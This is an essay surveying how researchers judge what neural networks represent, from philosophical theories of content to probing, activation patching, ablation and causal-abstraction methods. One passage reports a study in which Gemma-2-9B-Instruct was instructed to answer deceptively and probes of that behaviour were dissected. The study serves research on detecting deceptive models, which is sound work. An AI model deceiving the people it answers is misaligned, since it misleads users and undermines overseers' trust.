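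Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a network is the wrong way to find out what its states and outputs are about. As externalists, they hold that this content depends partly on relations to the world and to people. They compare content to money. Nobody could explain why a banknote is valuable by examining its fibres, because its value comes from what people do with it. Similarly, the output "550" from a credit-scoring network may mean that an applicant is a poor risk because of how the network came to be and how it is connected to human practices, and listing the network's weights would not show this.

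In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to be about it. Millière and Buckner explain that training a model to predict the next token gives its states functions related to text, while training it on people's judgements may also select states for how well they track the things the text describes. Whether a state is about Paris or only about the word "Paris" could then depend on a part of the model's training history that its activations don't show.

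The rival view is that the content relevant to behaviour is narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is inside the system. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, the lakes on Twin Earth contain a clear liquid that people can't distinguish from water by ordinary means but that isn't H₂O. Externalists hold that a person on Earth has beliefs about water, while an internally identical person on Twin Earth has beliefs about the other substance. The two people's beliefs have the same narrow content. Chalmers holds that mental states have both kinds of content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpreting AI systems.

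Narrow content is more useful for predicting a network's next output. Suppose we copied the cat-flap network to a place where the animals that look like cats belong to another species. After some years, an externalist might say that the copy's state had come to be about those animals. But given the same picture, the two networks would compute the same activations and both flaps would open. A difference in content that leaves the activations and weights unchanged can't change the response to a given picture.

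Someone who has a network's weights and an input picture can calculate the output without deciding what any internal state is about. Chalmers accepts that explanations in terms of algorithms often predict better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. People still want labels for internal states because nobody can run the calculation on pictures that don't exist yet, and a good label lets them guess how the network will treat a whole class of such pictures.

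But narrow content predicts action only in a limited sense. We may be able to use it to predict that the flap will open if the camera records a certain pattern. To predict that there will be a fox in the kitchen, we also need to know what foxes look like to this camera and how often they visit the garden. Externalists are right that activations alone don't predict action if "action" means an effect on the world.

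Cappelen and Dever also argue that people have always explained and justified one another's decisions without knowing anything about the neurons involved. They infer that we can explain a system without knowing its internal computations, and are tempted to call such knowledge irrelevant. This argument is more convincing for justification than for prediction. We can guess how another person will classify a stop sign with tape on it because we see much as they do and learned the word in similar ways. We have no such basis for guessing how the network will classify it. S is the property that would predict the network's response to the tape, and finding S means studying how the network processes photographs, whether or not S is what the network represents.

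### Criteria for language models

Harding turned the philosophers' conditions into tests for language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it satisfies three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this, and its average error gives a minimum for how much. If half the sentences have a singular subject, there is 1 bit to know, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8.
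2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. The test is to remove the information, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to take an input on which the model fails, move the activations towards the true value, and see whether the output improves.

The phrase "in the expected way" excludes some misleading results. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model switched to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its answer might be worse, but it would still be singular, so the intervention would have disturbed something else.

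Since nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention a removes information from the activations h if, for every plausible and successful probe g,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The intervention must make every such probe less certain of its answer. If a probe's probability for "singular" falls from 95 to 50 per cent, for example, its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. Probes for other properties should give almost the same answers as before. Harding presents this as an ideal that experiments can only approximate, since no one can train every plausible probe or check every other property.

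She illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case. BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it is representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would shift BERT's activations until the probes classified the word as a noun. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that would be some evidence for the suspicion.

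Others have adopted these criteria, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses them as its definition of a representation. But Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions alone can't establish that a state is capable of being wrong. We need a theory of what the state is supposed to be about before we can correct it. Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task and its measure of success. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests another source for the standard of correctness. Its example is a hypothetical network that implements a simple circuit on nearly all inputs. One step of the circuit checks whether two items are the same. If the network's state for "same" occurs when the items are different, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation, and that may help explain why the final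 label is wrong.

Yetman (2025) proposes in *Representation in large language models* that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions are together sufficient, but perhaps not all necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink it was printed with, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver who uses it only to find the way.

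The two proposals differ most over whether a finding should apply beyond a single task. Harding's criteria concern one task at a time. Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour in every task to which the feature is relevant, just as a map of Toronto helps someone find the way between any two points in the city. A finding that met Yetman's standard would be more useful for prediction, because it would cover untested circumstances, but it would also be much harder to establish. Experiments on one set of prompts come closer to meeting Harding's criteria.

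Yetman also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that accuracy doesn't determine success. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, while a driver who stays on the highways may do well with a map on which only the highways are right. Success also doesn't show that there was a map. In Yetman's example, Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have had a map in her head, but she could also have tried every street or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. So a researcher who finds an accurate map inside a network still has to find out how the later layers use it before predicting what the network will do.

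## Does finding information inside a model show that the model uses it?

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how a model works. The probe may have learned to compute the answer from activations that contain little more than the input. Or the activations may contain the answer, but the model may not use it. Researchers developed checks for both problems in 2019 and 2020, and most later experiments build on them.

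### Random labels and deliberate forgetting

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to detect when a probe learns a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. Knowing English doesn't help with random labels, so any accuracy above chance must come from memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

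A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on parts of speech alone would not have shown this difference between the probes. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

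A selective probe still leaves open whether the model does anything with parts of speech. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, put this question to BERT by removing the information and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the commonest label. For comparison they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT got 94 per cent of the words right. (It could see them in this experiment, so the task was easy.)

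| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance. Six properties are too few to say much about the correlation, but the phrase result alone is a good counterexample to the idea that a model uses any information a probe can find in it. The result applies only to the last layer, because earlier layers could already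 have used phrase boundaries. However, when BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase starts lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent.

### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-known case in which probing and intervention agree is Othello-GPT, a small transformer described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without being shown a board or told the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

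The legal moves in Othello depend on who owns each disc, and ownership keeps changing as discs flip. Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the state of every square. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

The researchers then altered the network's internal board by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed one chosen disc in the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer as the computation continued, then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed nine moves, for example, they took the network's nine most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the network's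 original predictions. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). This second result is an impressive test of prediction because the network's training can't have included such boards.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had labelled discs as black or white, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the same direction can't represent both "mine" and "black". With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares, against 75 per cent with colour labels. Adding the "mine" direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves about as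 reliably as the earlier, more elaborate edits had, with an average of 0.10 errors.

When it is Black's turn, "the black discs" and "my discs" are the same discs, so we might say that the two labels differ in sense but not in reference. This is an interpretation, since Nanda and colleagues don't use Frege's terms. The form of the information still matters in practice, because someone who used only linear probes and labelled the discs by color would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

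A probe's score can also be misleadingly high, because much of a board can be predicted from the moves without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a baseline that puts each disc where a player placed it and never flips it. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so it must be detecting flips too. *MetaOthello* (2026), which extends the experiment to conflicting sets of rules, reports that others have replicated the original finding with different architectures and training methods.

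Even here, the board doesn't explain everything, because the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network sometimes works out all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, starting around the middle of a game and more often towards the end. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may use something cruder than a full board. But editing the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

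### Where probing and patching disagree

Othello-GPT more or less had to work out the state of the board to predict legal moves. In other networks, the information that probes find is less closely tied to the output, and probing and intervention often lead to different conclusions.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects. Such a network cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds an extra token, called CLS, which gathers information from the others and supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang trained theirs on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes on the test images. They then looked for the total count with linear probes and with patching.

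In one experiment, researchers gave a network that counts objects one image of a square and a rectangle, and another of only the square. At a middle layer, they copied the activation at the square's position in the two-object image into the same position in the one-object image, a technique called patching. The square was identical in both images, but the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The square's token therefore influenced the count, although linear probes were poor at recovering the count from object tokens at those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the end.

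By the final layers, the CLS token has already collected the information needed for the answer, so the model no longer uses the object tokens and the count in them is left over. The result for the middle layers is harder to explain. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that CLS draws on weak traces of the count in the object tokens and is still receiving updates, which would explain why patching CLS at that stage has so little effect. This fits the results with more objects, where patches often moved the answer towards the right number without reaching it. Another possibility is that the tokens hold the count in a form that linear probes miss, as with the colours in Othello. The study patched 20 pairs of images and used one trained network.

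Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which they could write down the intermediate steps in advance. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a position D, and have to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. With N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the task is to find the tens digit of 345. B to the power D is 10, and dividing 345 by 10 gives 34.5, which rounds down to 34. The remainder after dividing 34 by 10 is 4. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83 per cent on combinations of number and base that they had not seen.

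Probes suggest that the networks follow the formula. At the position of the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction, and the quotient, before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. Predicting the same quantities directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25 and 0.50. A reason for caution is that these quantities could already be decoded fairly well from untrained networks, and for the quotients, training never closed more than about a third of the remaining gap to perfect prediction.

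If the token for D passes the quotient to the positions that produce the answer, then replacing what it passes with material from a run on another problem, called the donor, should change the answer whenever the donor's quotient gives a different digit. For example, if the donor has 872 in place of 345, its quotient is 87 and the answer should become 7. Darade and Thorat ran this test on many problems. Donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer, while donors that differed only in D produced the donor's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The token therefore passes on D, the position of the wanted digit, and not the quotient, although probes find the quotient at that token.

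Darade and Thorat searched more widely for the connections the networks need and found that N, B and D travel mostly separately to the answer positions and combine there. They did not fully work out that last stage. The networks may still do something like division there, but a researcher who trusted the probes would have looked for it in the wrong place.

The results in Rodrigues and Kang (2026), *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, are harder to interpret. A hierarchical reasoning model is a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slowly and one quickly. By the last step, probes could detect properties such as whether a Sudoku solution broke a rule or a maze path was valid, with about 90 per cent accuracy. Deleting the directions the probes used did no more damage than deleting random ones. In mazes, probes could decode information about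 the whole path from both states, but they did not reveal that the two states affected the output differently. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 per cent from step 4 onward, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the end.

It is tempting to conclude that the network ignores what the probes found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this doesn't follow. To delete a direction w of length 1 from an activation h, one computes

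h′ = h − (h · w)w

Suppose the activation has two entries that both hold the same value y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second entry, and so can the model. Jiang tested this on networks that keep track of simple running facts, such as how deeply brackets are nested. A new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the old one had been in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until linear probes failed, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

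So the network Rodrigues and Kang studied may well depend on the information, even though it doesn't depend on those particular directions. They suspect that the information is spread widely. When they removed the 50 most important features according to a sparse autoencoder, the effect was no greater than when they removed 50 at random.

### Which part of a probe's direction matters

Changing activations along a probe's direction does sometimes change the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with such a direction and investigated which parts of it cause the change. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively when labelling factual statements true or false.

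They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation h into features, each with a direction d and a strength f. If w is the probe's direction, its score is then roughly a sum over features:

w · h ≈ f(1)[w · d(1)] + f(2)[w · d(2)] + …

To see what the probe relies on, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by w · d, which is largest for those whose directions lie closest to the probe's. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

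They then removed features in groups. Removing features near the top of both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the size of the group. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features mostly affected the probe's score.

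Part of this contrast is built in, because a feature had to affect the output to get onto both lists. The contrast was also weaker when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half (12.2 against 8.5 per cent). It seems more useful to compare features chosen by direction alone with features chosen using their strengths as well. Ranking by w · d leaves out f, so a feature can lie very close to the probe's direction and contribute nothing because it is hardly ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues took the strengths into account, removing the selected features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the features closest in direction. The probe did contain some information about what drives the answer, but its direction alone was not enough to identify the relevant features well.

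### A small part of the activity with wide effects

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked in the opposite order in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They started with directions that affect what the model says, then examined what information those directions carry and which tasks depend on them.

For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

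J = average of [change in final activation / change in activation at this layer]

The model's last step turns final activations into scores for words. Combining J with that step gives one direction for every word (strictly, every token) in the vocabulary. Adding a word's direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. Averaging over many texts keeps the direction from reflecting how one particular text uses the word. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such rates of change. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, can account for.

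When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

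The researchers also used the lens to examine ordinary probes. For 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "China", they built a probe for that step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracting the average for all the intermediate steps. They then split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it gave the intended answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and that fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space activity for the concept fixed. Most of what this probe picks up therefore has little effect on the answer except through changes in J-space activity.

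Another experiment shows that Claude also uses the rest of the activity. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks, and the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When the task was to name the language, Claude said French. When it was to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude went on in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. Claude must have information about the language to continue in it, so it presumably uses some that the swap didn't change.

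In a similar test, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, though the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks.

So whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. The same label, in the same passage, determines the answer to one question and makes no difference to another. A broader experiment, which deleted the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, also affected some tasks much more than others. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. J-space never accounted for more than 10 per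 cent of the variance in activations.

J-space is connected to speech partly by definition, since the researchers chose its directions for their effect on words. Its connection to unspoken reasoning is an empirical finding, but an inconsistent one. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Some of the failures may be because the lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. The researchers also can't yet predict which tasks will depend on J-space, which limits its value for predicting behaviour.

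### What a successful probe licenses

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. They can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise the object. The paper advises researchers to treat the presence of information, its use and the role it plays as separate claims. For instance, Huang and Chang's middle-layer patches show that the tokens for objects affect the count, but not what they contribute to it.

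A probe that passes a control for memorising and beats a sensible baseline shows that the network still has the information at that layer, at least on inputs like those tested. But the layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the most important one. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, deletion did the most damage at a different layer from the one where probes did best. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing, since it may be there in another form.

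## How can interventions mislead about what drives behaviour?

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that an activation affects the output. But it also puts the network into a new state, in which the network may behave differently than it would without the intervention.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An activation usually carries several pieces of information, so researchers often patch a single direction instead of the whole activation. Call the run that supplies the new value the source, and the run that receives it the base. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

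h′ = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v

The patch gives the base activation the source's score along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Researchers often find a suitable v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v step by step until the patch changes the output as intended.

Such a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use v, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged, using three internal numbers:

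h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third number carries x to the output. The first also equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), adds 2 to each of them. The numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the source's answer, even though the third number, the only one the network normally uses, still has the base's value. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into the second, which is normally dormant.

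Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched each one between sentences in which the two names had swapped places. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent means the preference is gone and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

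| What they patched | Perceptron in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "ignores" refers only to the heads that copy the name.) The learned direction in the perceptron seems important, but patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed even when the perceptron has learned nothing.

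Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion also covers explanations that seem good. They also argue that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-number network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the coordinates used to describe its activations, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries x. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

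Patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it, but only when the rest moves the output the opposite way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why. If we split a change into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of patching them separately add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching everything. In the three-number network, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the output by 4, (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4, and the third number raises it by 4. The total is 4, which is the difference in output between the two inputs. Patching along roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) would raise the output by 8.3, more than twice as much as replacing the entire activation.

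DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training rewards a larger effect without limit. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead retrained it to change the output by as much as switching the whole input does. Across fourteen models, this reduced the effect of patches just before the output from far above that level to close to it. A larger effect is therefore not in itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept. The whole-activation patch is a useful comparison because it involves no training.

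### Backup components

Ablating a component can also change the output by less than the component normally contributes. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 2 points only when A's output is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 1 point, and a researcher who didn't know about B would greatly underestimate A's contribution.

The study that identified the name-copying heads in GPT-2 also found backup heads that behave somewhat like them. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda showed that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A component whose ablation has a small average effect may therefore still matter a great deal on prompts where nothing compensates for it.

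Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that dealt with this problem. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts what the movement will be. The normal pattern of activity soon returned when experimenters briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. Silencing one side at a time would not have revealed that each side could restore the other. Researchers can similarly ablate suspected backups together in a network, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and even more groups of three or more.

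Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance too. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but a bird with permanent damage there eventually recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect isn't a measure of what the region itself does.

### Activations the model never produces

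An intervention can disturb a network's later layers by giving them activations unlike any they normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions produce such activations. These are harmless if they have no effect on later layers, but they can also activate pathways that the network doesn't use in normal runs.

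Even copying an activation from a real input can create an unnatural state, because the surrounding activations come from a different input. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the activations at the adjective and the verb of a movie review with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. At two layers of Pythia-410m, this changed the output about 20 per cent more than replacing the entire review did.

It is difficult to tell whether an intervention worked through the model's usual mechanism, since nobody knows for certain what that mechanism is. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this difficulty by planting extra pathways in four language models. A planted unit computes

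a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the activation it reads, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can push u · x above b and activate it. Liu and Chen made 1.4 million interventions, for instance to change "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They compared the results with the planted units on and off. If the answer changed to "she" only when the units were on, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

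On the pronoun task, these cases could not be reliably detected by measuring how far the altered activation was from the nearest normal one. This distance had an AUC-ROC of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, which is worse than guessing. Interventions that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than those that didn't.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This gave an AUC-ROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC-ROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

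DAS was particularly likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran it on models containing the more detectable kinds of pathway, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. Results from unmodified models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons with values outside their normal ranges. The figure reached about 30 per cent in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test the researchers had barred DAS from using the directions along which activations normally vary most. Their check would have missed unusual combinations of values that were each within the normal range.

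### Several explanations for one network

Even if every intervention is sound, more than one explanation may fit the results, a problem known as non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

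They then ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, as if it were a complete network. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on all the test inputs. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

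The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

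They acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Two ways of computing XOR give the same answers, just as adding a number to itself gives the same result as multiplying it by two. XOR has only four inputs, ignoring the small amount of noise in this experiment, so explanations that agree on all four make the same predictions about answers. A language model's task has far too many inputs to test them all, and two circuits that agree on a sample may disagree on the next prompt.

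### Matching a network to an algorithm

The most developed account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm is causal abstraction. It treats the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a mapping τ from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that, for every intervention i on the network in a chosen set,

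τ(network after i) = algorithm after the matching intervention

So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then carry it out on the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a task given to children and chimpanzees, in which they judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation. A simple algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results. In a hand-built network for the task, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the items in the first pair match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so τ can compute the variable "first pair matches" by checking whether the two neurons' values are equal.

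To test this, an experimenter gives the network two circles followed by a star and a moon. Only one pair matches, so the answer is no. The experimenter then replaces the two neurons' activations with those from an input whose first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should become yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

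Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations, usually by a rotation that DAS learns, and then look for the variable in the result. A perfect score shows that the network and algorithm agree under matching interventions. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

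The definition doesn't require the transformation to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the transformation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations at each layer. A flexible enough mapping can then in effect identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Another is that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that leads to it, so the mapping can translate a changed variable into an activation that gives the required answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs could be listed and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

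The experiments went further than the theorem by finding a match even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to match untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random, to an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a powerful non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent. An untrained model has no method for finding the right name, so the mapping must have supplied it. Hewitt and Liang had found the same fault in probes, which can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network.

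### Restricting the claim

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings, they got a near-perfect match only in the fully trained model, and accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability. But they had no principled reason to stop at linear mappings, which can also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that store sequences this way, though they knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable had to be read non-linearly.

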